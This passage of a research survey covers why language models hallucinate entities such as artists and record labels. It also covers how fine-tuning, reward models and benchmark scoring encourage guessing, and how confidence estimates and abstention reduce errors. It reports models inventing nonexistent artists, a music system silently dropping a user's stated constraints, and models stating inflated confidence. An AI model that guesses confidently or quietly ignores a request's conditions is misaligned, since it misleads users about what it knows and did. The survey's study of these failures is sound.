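*MISHAP-Bench* (2026) found signs that models that take sound as input often accept plausible musical claims without enough support. Qwen2.5-Omni had low hallucination rates for speech and everyday sounds, but it abstained on roughly three-quarters of the knowledge questions in those categories. Some of those questions may have been answerable.

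### Artists and tracks that do not exist

A model has more room to invent when it recommends artists, because it has to come up with the names itself. *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a YouTube Music feature in which Google's Gemini suggests unfamiliar artists and explains why a listener might like them. During development, the model suggested nonexistent artists such as "Gavin DeBardeleben" and "Chhet Sokun", the second made from real Khmer syllables. It also recommended people who were not musicians, including a film director and a screenwriter.

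The finished system looks up every suggested artist in a database of known entities and drops any name without a match. This should remove most invented artists, but it would also remove real ones missing from the database. Liu and colleagues note that the invented names look just like those of real little-known artists. The lookup also cannot verify the model's reason for recommending a real artist.

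Wang and colleagues on the Melo team studied a related problem, which is how often their music system misidentifies the entity in a request. They ran the system on the model Kimi K2.5 and tested it with 298 deliberately difficult requests. Without any checks, it misidentified the entity in 17.4 per cent of the requests that involved a particular artist, song or other entity. Looking up each possible meaning in the catalogue reduced this to 13.4 per cent. Adding instructions on how to weigh the results, and rules that block a search when the evidence is weak, reduced it to 9.6 per cent. Most of the errors without checks were empty results, so even then the system chose a wrong entity in fewer than 9 per cent of these requests. All the requests were for a Chinese music service, and ordinary ones would probably produce fewer errors.

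A playlist of real tracks can still be a poor answer. Asked for slow Mongolian-language rock from the 1960s by female singers, Melo found nothing. It then silently dropped the decade, the language, the tempo and the requirement for female singers, and returned twenty tracks, including songs by the male singer Tengger and the band Tang Dynasty.

The measured rate of invented tracks also depends on how researchers match titles to a catalogue. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) points out that studies of recommendation systems usually report the share of suggestions found in the catalogue but not how often the matching is wrong. A strict method could count "Yesterday (Remastered)" as an invention because the catalogue lists only "Yesterday", while a loose one could accept an invented title that differs from a real one by a single word.

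## Do later training and grading reward guessing?

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but parts of it encourage guessing. Some training examples contain answers that the model has no way of knowing, and scoring systems often give a guess more credit than "I don't know". Experiments show fairly clearly that this kind of scoring makes models guess more. How much public benchmarks contribute to guessing in finished chatbots is much less certain.

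### Training on answers the model does not know

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. One example might pair the question "Which label issued 'Tin Harbour Lights'?" with the answer "Pellwick Records". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to use facts it has already learned. If not, the example may teach it to answer such questions with any plausible label.

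Researchers had suspected this for some time before Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested it on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To find out which facts the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. One unknown fact was that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized question sets with different shares of unknown facts.

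The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and the unknown facts did most of their harm after it had learned them. When every fact in the training set was unknown, the model answered 37.5 per cent of new questions correctly if training stopped early, but only 25.8 per cent after 50 passes through the data. Its accuracy on questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent between those two points.

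A simple formula explained 86 per cent of the variation in test accuracy (in per cent):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K is the share of the training set consisting of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, learning that half costs about 4 points. Types of fact that did not appear in the training set suffered too, though less.

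Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Per 100 questions, the replacement reduced wrong answers from 57 to 22, but it also reduced right answers from 43 to 36.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied what a model does with questions it cannot answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, they were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the second set moved towards an even split between B and C, which it had learned was the best blind guess for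 questions like those in its training set.

Kang and colleagues also trained a model on trivia in which the answer to every unfamiliar question was "I don't know". The model then gave this reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions, familiarity made no difference to how often the model abstained.

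They also used reinforcement learning, which makes replies that earn high rewards more likely. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, a guess could never score worse than an abstention, and the models guessed more often as questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, a guess did better on average only if it had more than a 60 per cent chance of being right, and the models abstained more often on less familiar questions.

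### Guessing or forgetting?

More recent work confirms that learning unknown facts does harm, but suggests that much of the harm comes from forgetting facts the model already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the earlier experiment with three open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest, accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93 per cent, then fell to 78 per cent as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy showed no such fall when the training set contained only known facts.

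Learning unknown facts does more damage when the names in them resemble real ones, which suggests that the model isn't simply learning to answer regardless of what it knows. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model the countries of invented places. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million facts about the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million about the codes reduced it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, names that mixed real fragments with code fell in between, and the loss grew with their similarity to real names.

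They propose that the model stores similar names in overlapping form, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. This fits the results well but does not fully rule out a habit of guessing. The codes look nothing like place names, so a model could learn to guess only when a name looks real. The model could also originally answer the test questions, so they measure how much it forgot, while the experiments by Kang and colleagues show what it does when it never knew the answer. Both effects could occur in the same model.

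Forgetting is at least partly avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalised later versions for departing from the copy's output probabilities. This reduced forgetting from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. In a more realistic test on 15,000 general instructions, the same method reduced forgetting from 7.4 points to 1.7.

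The mixture of facts in the training set also matters. For *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues invented people with four attributes, such as a university and a year of birth. They taught a small model some of these facts before fine-tuning and left others unknown. When every fine-tuning example about one attribute used an unknown fact, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Even a few unknown facts did severe damage if the training set had no known facts of the same type. By this reasoning, a handful of questions about which record labels released obscure singles could do more harm alone than in a set that also covered famous records.

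After such training, the model relied less on the person's name when it answered. Adding a small number of known facts late in training largely restored its use of the name and reduced the errors. Developers have already acted on this research. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta kept Llama 3's fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Do people and reward models prefer confident answers?

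After supervised fine-tuning, developers often train the assistant on human preferences. People choose the better of two replies, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide further training. If raters dislike replies that express doubt, this process will teach the assistant not to express it.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model to score differently worded answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's...") 0.82, and hedged ones ("I think it's...") −1.86. In the human preference data used to train the model, hedges appeared in 4.47 per cent of preferred texts and 5.02 per cent of rejected ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in the rejected texts. The raters therefore seem to have disliked hedging rather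 than favoured certainty, but the difference is small, and some hedged texts may have been rejected because they were worse answers.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by changing only the wording. They added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers and scored them with five reward models, including one that led a public ranking. When an answer was wrong, all five models scored the direct version higher than the hedged one significantly more often, although a hedged error is less misleading. Hedging the correct answer also made the models 22.6 per cent less accurate, on average, at choosing it over a wrong one. Removing the signal for hedging from the models' internal state greatly weakened this bias.

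*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar preference for replies with high confidence scores attached. However, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, describes a 2023 study in which preference training improved the confidence figures models gave when asked, although it made their internal probabilities less well calibrated.

These findings make it plausible that preference training discourages models from expressing doubt. Zhou and colleagues found that in the GPT-3 family, hedges were more common than emphatic phrases before training on human feedback and less common afterwards. But the reward-model tests compared hedged answers with direct ones and did not include plain abstentions, so they do not show whether a reward model would score "I don't know" below "Corran Records".

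### Why a guess never scores less than an abstention

Developers also judge their models by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply under such grading, however uncertain the model is. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer scores higher on average than abstaining. A model that guesses a random date for each of 3,650 unknown birthdays will get about ten right and rank above an otherwise identical model that abstains.

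Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in June 2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". Five of the ten came from the main ranking of HELM, an evaluation project, and three from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful reply gets a 3 or 4, and a fair one with problems such as factual errors gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a false answer. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, but that doesn't solve the problem, because a well-calibrated model can still give mostly wrong answers.

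Several of these benchmarks test mathematics, programming or following instructions, where an attempt is often worth making even if it may fail. The survey shows that the best-known scores ignore abstention, but it has less to say about tests of recalled facts. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, with these results:

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
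| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Make a best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Make a best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the question, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also gives almost four times as many wrong answers. An earlier comparison, which Kalai and colleagues took from OpenAI's report on GPT-5, showed the same pattern, though GPT-5-mini's figures were somewhat higher, at 22 per cent correct and 26 per cent wrong.

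The last two rows show that o4-mini's advantage came from guessing, because GPT-5-mini overtook it once both models were told to guess. They also give a rough measure of over-abstention. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about another 62 per cent of the questions, but the share it got right rose by only about 6 points. If its other answers stayed the same, about nine in ten of the added answers were wrong.

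### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which the question includes the scoring rule. A question might state that a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one earns, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50 per cent likely to be right. The model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

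For a threshold of 75 per cent, the rule can either deduct 3 points for a wrong answer or give 0.75 points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. The two versions are equivalent, because subtracting 0.75 from every score in the second and dividing by 0.25 gives the first. Kalai and colleagues gave credit for abstentions in their main experiment because they considered it easier to understand, and then converted the scores.

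In February 2026 the team tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 graded the replies. Each model also answered the questions without any scoring rule. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the experiment's code, the team collected these answers only once and rescored them at each penalty, because a model cannot adapt to a penalty it has not been told about.

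The team then measured the effect of a simple method for reducing hallucinations:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model sees both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

When the penalty for errors stated in the question was zero, the system's third step was to pick the better of the two answers rather than abstain. The table shows average scores per question for two of the models.

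| Model and method | Plain question, no penalty (accuracy) | Plain question, penalty 1 | Stated rule, no penalty | Stated rule, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, one answer | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, answering twice | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5, one answer | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5, answering twice | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Answering twice lowered Gemini 3 Pro's plain accuracy by 10 points and GPT-5's by 7, so a developer who looked only at the first column would reject the method. But it also reduced the share of wrong answers (the difference between the first two columns) from 28 to 9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44 to 14 per cent for GPT-5. With a stated rule, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty.

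The penalty and the stated rule each contribute to this result. A penalty of 1 already favours the method of answering twice on the plain questions, so the penalty reverses the ranking whether or not the question mentions it. With no penalty, the stated rule favours the method because the system chooses between its two answers instead of abstaining. The stated rule also has an effect without a second answer, as telling GPT-5 that each error loses 1 point raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18.

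The models still answered too often. They abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero when they answered only once, which is worse than abstaining on every question. Those scores mean that fewer than three-quarters of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than nine in ten at a penalty of 9.

Newer models may do better. Gemini 4 Argon's score on AA-Omniscience would stay positive even at a penalty of 9, although that benchmark uses different questions.

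### Would different scores change the models?

People rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be for them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions that state no confidence threshold are closer to real use, and that a model which adjusts to a stated threshold may not choose a sensible one when the user gives none. A benchmark could leave the threshold out and set a suitable penalty for a wrong answer to each question, but someone would have to decide how serious each error is. The problem is easier for a particular product, where Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers could set the required level of certainty in the instructions a model receives before any user's question.

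A harder problem is that the experiment shows only which of two methods a given score favours. It does not show that benchmarks cause models to guess. In OpenAI's 2025 announcement of the theory, Kalai and colleagues wrote that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They claim that developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their scores, so over time these choices favour guessing.

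That is plausible but hard to test. Companies rarely publish the model versions they rejected or explain why they rejected them. Even if models from companies that emphasise accuracy guessed more, the cause could be differences in training data, human raters or customers. A convincing experiment would develop the same model twice, choosing between versions by accuracy the first time and by a score that penalises wrong answers the second. The reinforcement-learning results from Kang and colleagues come closest, since changing the reward for abstention changed what the models did. However, those rewards acted directly on training, whereas a public benchmark influences it only through developers' decisions.

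GPT-5-mini is also evidence that the pressure to favor guessing is not overwhelming. OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA and the leading benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. Better scoring would remove one reason to prefer models that guess, but it would not by itself correct a reward model that penalizes expressions of doubt or restore facts lost in fine-tuning.

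### Have benchmarks adopted penalties?

Some later evaluations penalise wrong answers, mostly through additional measures. AA-Omniscience, which appeared two months after OpenAI's announcement, penalises them but does not tell models the size of the penalty, so it is not a full open rubric. Kalai and colleagues also cite a net score in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Kalai and colleagues wanted the main benchmarks to change, and there is little sign that they have. *Jais 3* (November 2026), a report on a family of models for Arabic and English, still says that most benchmarks count only correct answers, although it cites the 2025 paper for this rather than a new survey.

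The report also compares models on SimpleQA Verified and an Arabic version of it. Most of the open models and two of the three frontier models guessed on almost every question they could not answer correctly. All six Jais 3 models, set to high reasoning effort, mostly abstained on such questions in both languages.

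## Can a model tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong?

A model can tell to some extent, since several measurements separate its right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance. The easiest measurement for a user to get is the confidence the model states when asked, but this is often too high, and in some tests it is almost unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers exposes many guesses but misses errors the model makes every time.

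### Six ways to estimate confidence

The rule for abstaining needs an estimate of p, the probability that an answer is right. The table lists the main ways to get one.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind the words of one answer | A probability, or a measure of how widely it is spread | Almost nothing, but many commercial services don't reveal these numbers |
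| Asking whether an answer is true | The question and a proposed answer | The probability of the word "true" | One short extra query, and access to the same numbers |
| Stated confidence | The question and a request for a rating | A percentage, or a phrase such as "very high" | A few extra words, with any model |
| Agreement | Several answers to the same question | The share that give the most common answer | About ten times the price of one answer for ten samples |
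| Semantic entropy | The same answers, grouped by meaning | Zero if all agree, and more the more they differ | The samples plus the grouping |
| Probe | The model's internal state as it answers | An estimated probability of error | Very little per answer, but developers need the model's weights and thousands of labelled examples |

Suppose the model gives "Pellwick" a probability of 0.6 and then "Records" a probability of 0.9. The whole answer has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers usually average over the length. A more serious problem is that the probability belongs to one wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that could reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Even if nearly all the model's probability is on Paris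 being the answer, it may be divided among the three wordings, so that none of them looks very likely.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the probability the model assigned to "true". That probability depends partly on who seems to have proposed the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense put identical answers in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. Across six open models, the probability of "true" was on average 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The gap was 18 points when the models stated their confidence as a percentage, and 27 points when they stated it in words that were then converted to numbers.

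Presenting an answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to make a model less overconfident. It is less clear whether this helps to find errors. The test covered all four options of each multiple-choice question, and three of the four were wrong, so anything that lowered the model's confidence in every option would have looked like an improvement.

### Semantic entropy of ten answers

Suppose a system asks a model ten times which label issued "Tin Harbour Lights", with some randomness in how the model picks its words. Five answers name Pellwick, three name Corran and two name a third label. The simplest estimate of how likely an answer is to be right is the share of answers that agree on it, which is 50 per cent for Pellwick. The version of this that takes the least compute is Kalai and colleagues' method of having the model answer twice and checking whether the answers are consistent.

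Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed in a 2024 paper, uses the whole split. A program first groups the answers that mean the same thing, for example by checking whether each one implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

For the ten answers above, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322, or about 1.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers were identical and 2.30 if each had a different label. A developer still needs questions with known answers to decide how much entropy is too much, because these values are not probabilities of being right.

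The program can group answers incorrectly. If it treated "Pellwick" and "Pellwick Records" as different labels, ten matching answers split evenly between the two names would score 0.69 instead of 0. The groups can also depend on the order in which the program compares the answers, as Li and Du (2026) note in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. Their alternative lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

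### The same mistake ten times

Suppose the Ostler Twins' one hit came out on Corran Records, a much more famous label. The model may link the duo with Corran so strongly that it wrongly names Corran in all ten samples. The semantic entropy is then 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) suspect that this failure may become more common as models improve, because stronger models make better-informed guesses and so repeat the same wrong guess more often. They propose pooling samples from different models. If five of the ten answers came from a second model that named Pellwick every time, the entropy would rise from 0 to 0.69. They tested 586 teams of similarly strong models, and 92 per cent separated right answers from wrong ones better than their best member did with the same number of samples. But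 the average gain over that member was under 2 per cent, and the questions were multiple-choice or mathematical. Pooling would also fail if both models had learned the same error from the same fan page.

A model can be confidently wrong on a question it can answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents such cases in several models, including larger ones and ones trained to follow instructions. In one test of a Mistral model, about 20 per cent of hallucinations had a probability above 0.5, the paper's threshold for certainty. Some of these errors also had low semantic entropy, so asking the same question again would probably not expose them. Rewording it might, if they resemble the "semantic illusions" that Kim and colleagues describe.

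### Chatbots that change their answers

A user can make a crude check for consistency by asking again on another day. In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, many answers were accurate, and there were clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases. In one, a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

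Full Fact also found errors that a chatbot could repeat every day for ten weeks. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A changed answer is also hard to interpret, because the company may have updated the model or a web search may have returned different pages. These questions also provide little evidence about obscure records, where guessing is probably more common.

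### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence figures can be accurate on average and still be useless for finding errors. Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets four right, and reports 40 per cent confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. It lacks discrimination, which means higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

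Expected calibration error measures the first property. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share right|.

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score depends on both discrimination and calibration. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

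The table compares three imaginary models that each get four of ten answers right.

| Model | Confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 40% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Inflated | 90% for the four right answers, 80% for the six wrong ones | 0.52 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Graded | 60% for five answers (three right), 20% for the other five (one right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

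The inflated model's calibration error is 0.4 × |0.9 − 1| + 0.6 × |0.8 − 0| = 0.52, the worst of the three. But withholding every answer with a confidence below 85 per cent would remove all six of its errors and keep all four right answers. Developers could also correct its figures by checking them against questions with known answers. No correction would help the constant model, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration for deciding which answers to withhold, although a threshold such as 75 per cent corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of being right only if the figures are calibrated.

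Calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. If all ten of the inflated model's answers were in a single bin, the model's calibration error would be 0.44. The Brier score doesn't use bins, but it also depends on how often a model is right, which makes models of different ability harder to compare.

### How later training changes calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues found that models that have only been pretrained are nearly always close to calibrated when they answer directly. They sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They tested more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The finding held on SimpleQA, and small models did about as well as large ones. Across questions where such a model's most common answer makes up half the samples, that answer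 should be right about half the time.

The explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining should leave little miscalibration, but it adds a condition. The model can learn to correct its level of agreement only if it can predict its likely answer before writing the first word. This is easy when the answer is the name of a record label and hard when it is the result of a long calculation.

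Post-training often makes calibration worse. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, a version trained to imitate example replies stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on human preferences did not. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the average calibration error of their six models was 6 points after pretraining and 22 points in normal chat use, while accuracy rose by about 5 points. Post-training caused most of the increase in calibration error, and the chat format added less than 3 points. These results fit the evidence that reward models give higher scores to confident wording. But a model can become overconfident and still give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones, so the results do not show that post-training destroys a model's ability to tell them apart.

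The effect of reasoning on calibration depends on which kind of confidence researchers measure. When Nakkiran and colleagues had pretrained models reason through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the models' answers agreed on it, so the models were underconfident. Some reasoning seems to help when models state their confidence. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then stayed about the same at high effort (0.121). Part of that improvement could come from more right answers.

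### The confidence that frontier models state

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models for an answer and a percentage on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered physical puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25 per cent each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, about level with a volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing with honest figures. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test.

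The questions about exact words, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*, are the closest to entity lookup. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on these and one other kind of question. On the kiosk questions, the better models stated a confidence of about 25 per cent, as they should when guessing, and were right somewhat more often than that.

Other tests are less encouraging. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 per cent in a question-answering test but was right about 82 per cent of the time. Nearly all its confidence figures were between 90 and 100, so a threshold would have done little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5's figures varied more, and were close to calibrated in the standard version of the test and slightly too high when the evidence was buried.

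Models can be far worse at predicting their own success on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open problems in geometric analysis. Its average stated chance of success was 62 per cent, but it solved only 10 per cent. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, whereas stating 10 per cent for every problem would have scored about 0.09. Its calibration error of 0.513 almost equals the gap between the two averages, which means the model was overconfident at practically every level of confidence it stated. Research mathematics is very different from recalling facts such as an artist's record label, so these results may not apply to questions about named entities.

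These tests mostly concern calibration. The most pessimistic evidence on discrimination comes from *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), in which six frontier models guessed the ages of writers. For five of the six, stated confidence either had no useful relation to whether an answer was right or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a confidence figure was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. Models may have little basis for confidence when guessing ages from writing, so the result may not carry over to factual questions.

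Small models often state near-maximum confidence whatever the question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters do this more than 90 per cent of the time, although their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does. A model can therefore contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found direct evidence of this. A simple readout of the models' internal state gave well-calibrated estimates of accuracy, but stated confidence depended on a different and almost unrelated part of that state. Adjusting stated confidence to match the internal estimate reduced calibration error.

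### A probe for invented names

A probe reads the model's internal state directly. Ferrando and colleagues found familiarity signals that respond to names, and Wagner's readout of whether a question is answerable hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, instead trained probes on real and invented details, so that a system could flag a suspect name or date while the model was still writing.

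The researchers first collected long answers full of names, dates, citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out each entity, searched the web for it, and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated. A correct name, such as "Pellwick Records", would therefore count as a hallucination if the search failed to confirm it, so a probe trained on these labels may partly learn to detect obscure entities.

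The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of 50 labels. When the team planted 904 errors in Wikipedia text, the labelling system caught 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged entities.

For each token, the simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a late layer of the model and converts it into a probability. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version also makes small changes to the model's weights using LoRA. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B on long answers and on short trivia answers.

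| Method | Long answers | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The comparison on long answers is a little unfair to semantic entropy, because the team had to adapt it from short ones. The probes also had an advantage on trivia, since their training included questions from the same set. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of token probabilities did slightly better on trivia than the simple probe (0.94 against 0.92) and took almost no extra computation. Still, the probes' lead on long answers is large, and it held on medical questions that were not in their training data.

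A probe trained on one model detected invented entities in another model's text nearly as well as in its own model's. It must therefore be detecting more than the internal uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. It may rely partly on the reading model's knowledge to detect doubtful names, whichever model wrote them.

Some errors contain no invented entity to detect. If Corran Records is a real record company, an answer that credits it with "Tin Harbour Lights" gets only the relation wrong. The labels sometimes covered whole phrases and so caught errors of this kind, but Obeso and colleagues regard such errors as the main gap in their approach.

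Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop answers. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80 per cent of the questions and got fewer than 30 per cent of its attempts right. With monitoring, the system cut the model off and replied that it did not know as soon as the probe's score for any token passed a threshold. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. They judge that impractical for people who expect a system to be both accurate and helpful.

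## How much does withholding doubtful answers reduce errors?

Withholding doubtful answers can remove most of a model's errors, but it always removes some correct answers as well. In Obeso and colleagues' work, about half of the correct answers were lost. The size of the loss depends mainly on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and on whether the questions resemble those that developers used to set the threshold. Telling a model to answer only when it is sure is much easier, but the effect varies enormously between models.

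### From a score to a decision

In selective answering, the model produces a candidate answer and the system gives it a confidence score, based for example on token probabilities or agreement between samples. Developers calibrate the score by measuring what share of answers with a given score are correct on questions held out from training. This turns the score into an estimated probability that the answer is correct. The system releases the answer if the estimate is above a chosen threshold and otherwise replies "I don't know."

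Suppose a model answers 100 questions about record labels with calibrated confidence. It is 90 per cent confident in 40 answers, of which 36 are right. It is 60 per cent confident in 30, of which 18 are right, and 20 per cent confident in the other 30, of which 6 are right.

| Rule | Answers released | Errors | Correct answers lost | Errors among answers | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
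|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 20 | −60 |
| Threshold of 50% | 70 | 16 | 6 | 23% | **38** | 6 |
| Threshold of 75% | 40 | 4 | 24 | 10% | 32 | **24** |

The threshold of 50 per cent scores best when the penalty for an error is 1 point, and the threshold of 75 per cent scores best when it is 3, as the formula L/(1 + L) predicts, where L is the penalty. The two thresholds differ only in whether they release the 30 answers at 60 per cent confidence. Of these answers, 18 are right and 12 are wrong, so releasing them raises the score by 6 points when the penalty is 1 and lowers it by 18 when the penalty is 3.

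The first errors can be removed with little loss of correct answers. Raising the confidence threshold from zero to 50 per cent prevents 24 errors and loses 6 correct answers, but raising it to 75 per cent prevents only 12 more errors and loses another 18 correct answers. Better confidence scores would improve this trade-off.

### A trained answer checker

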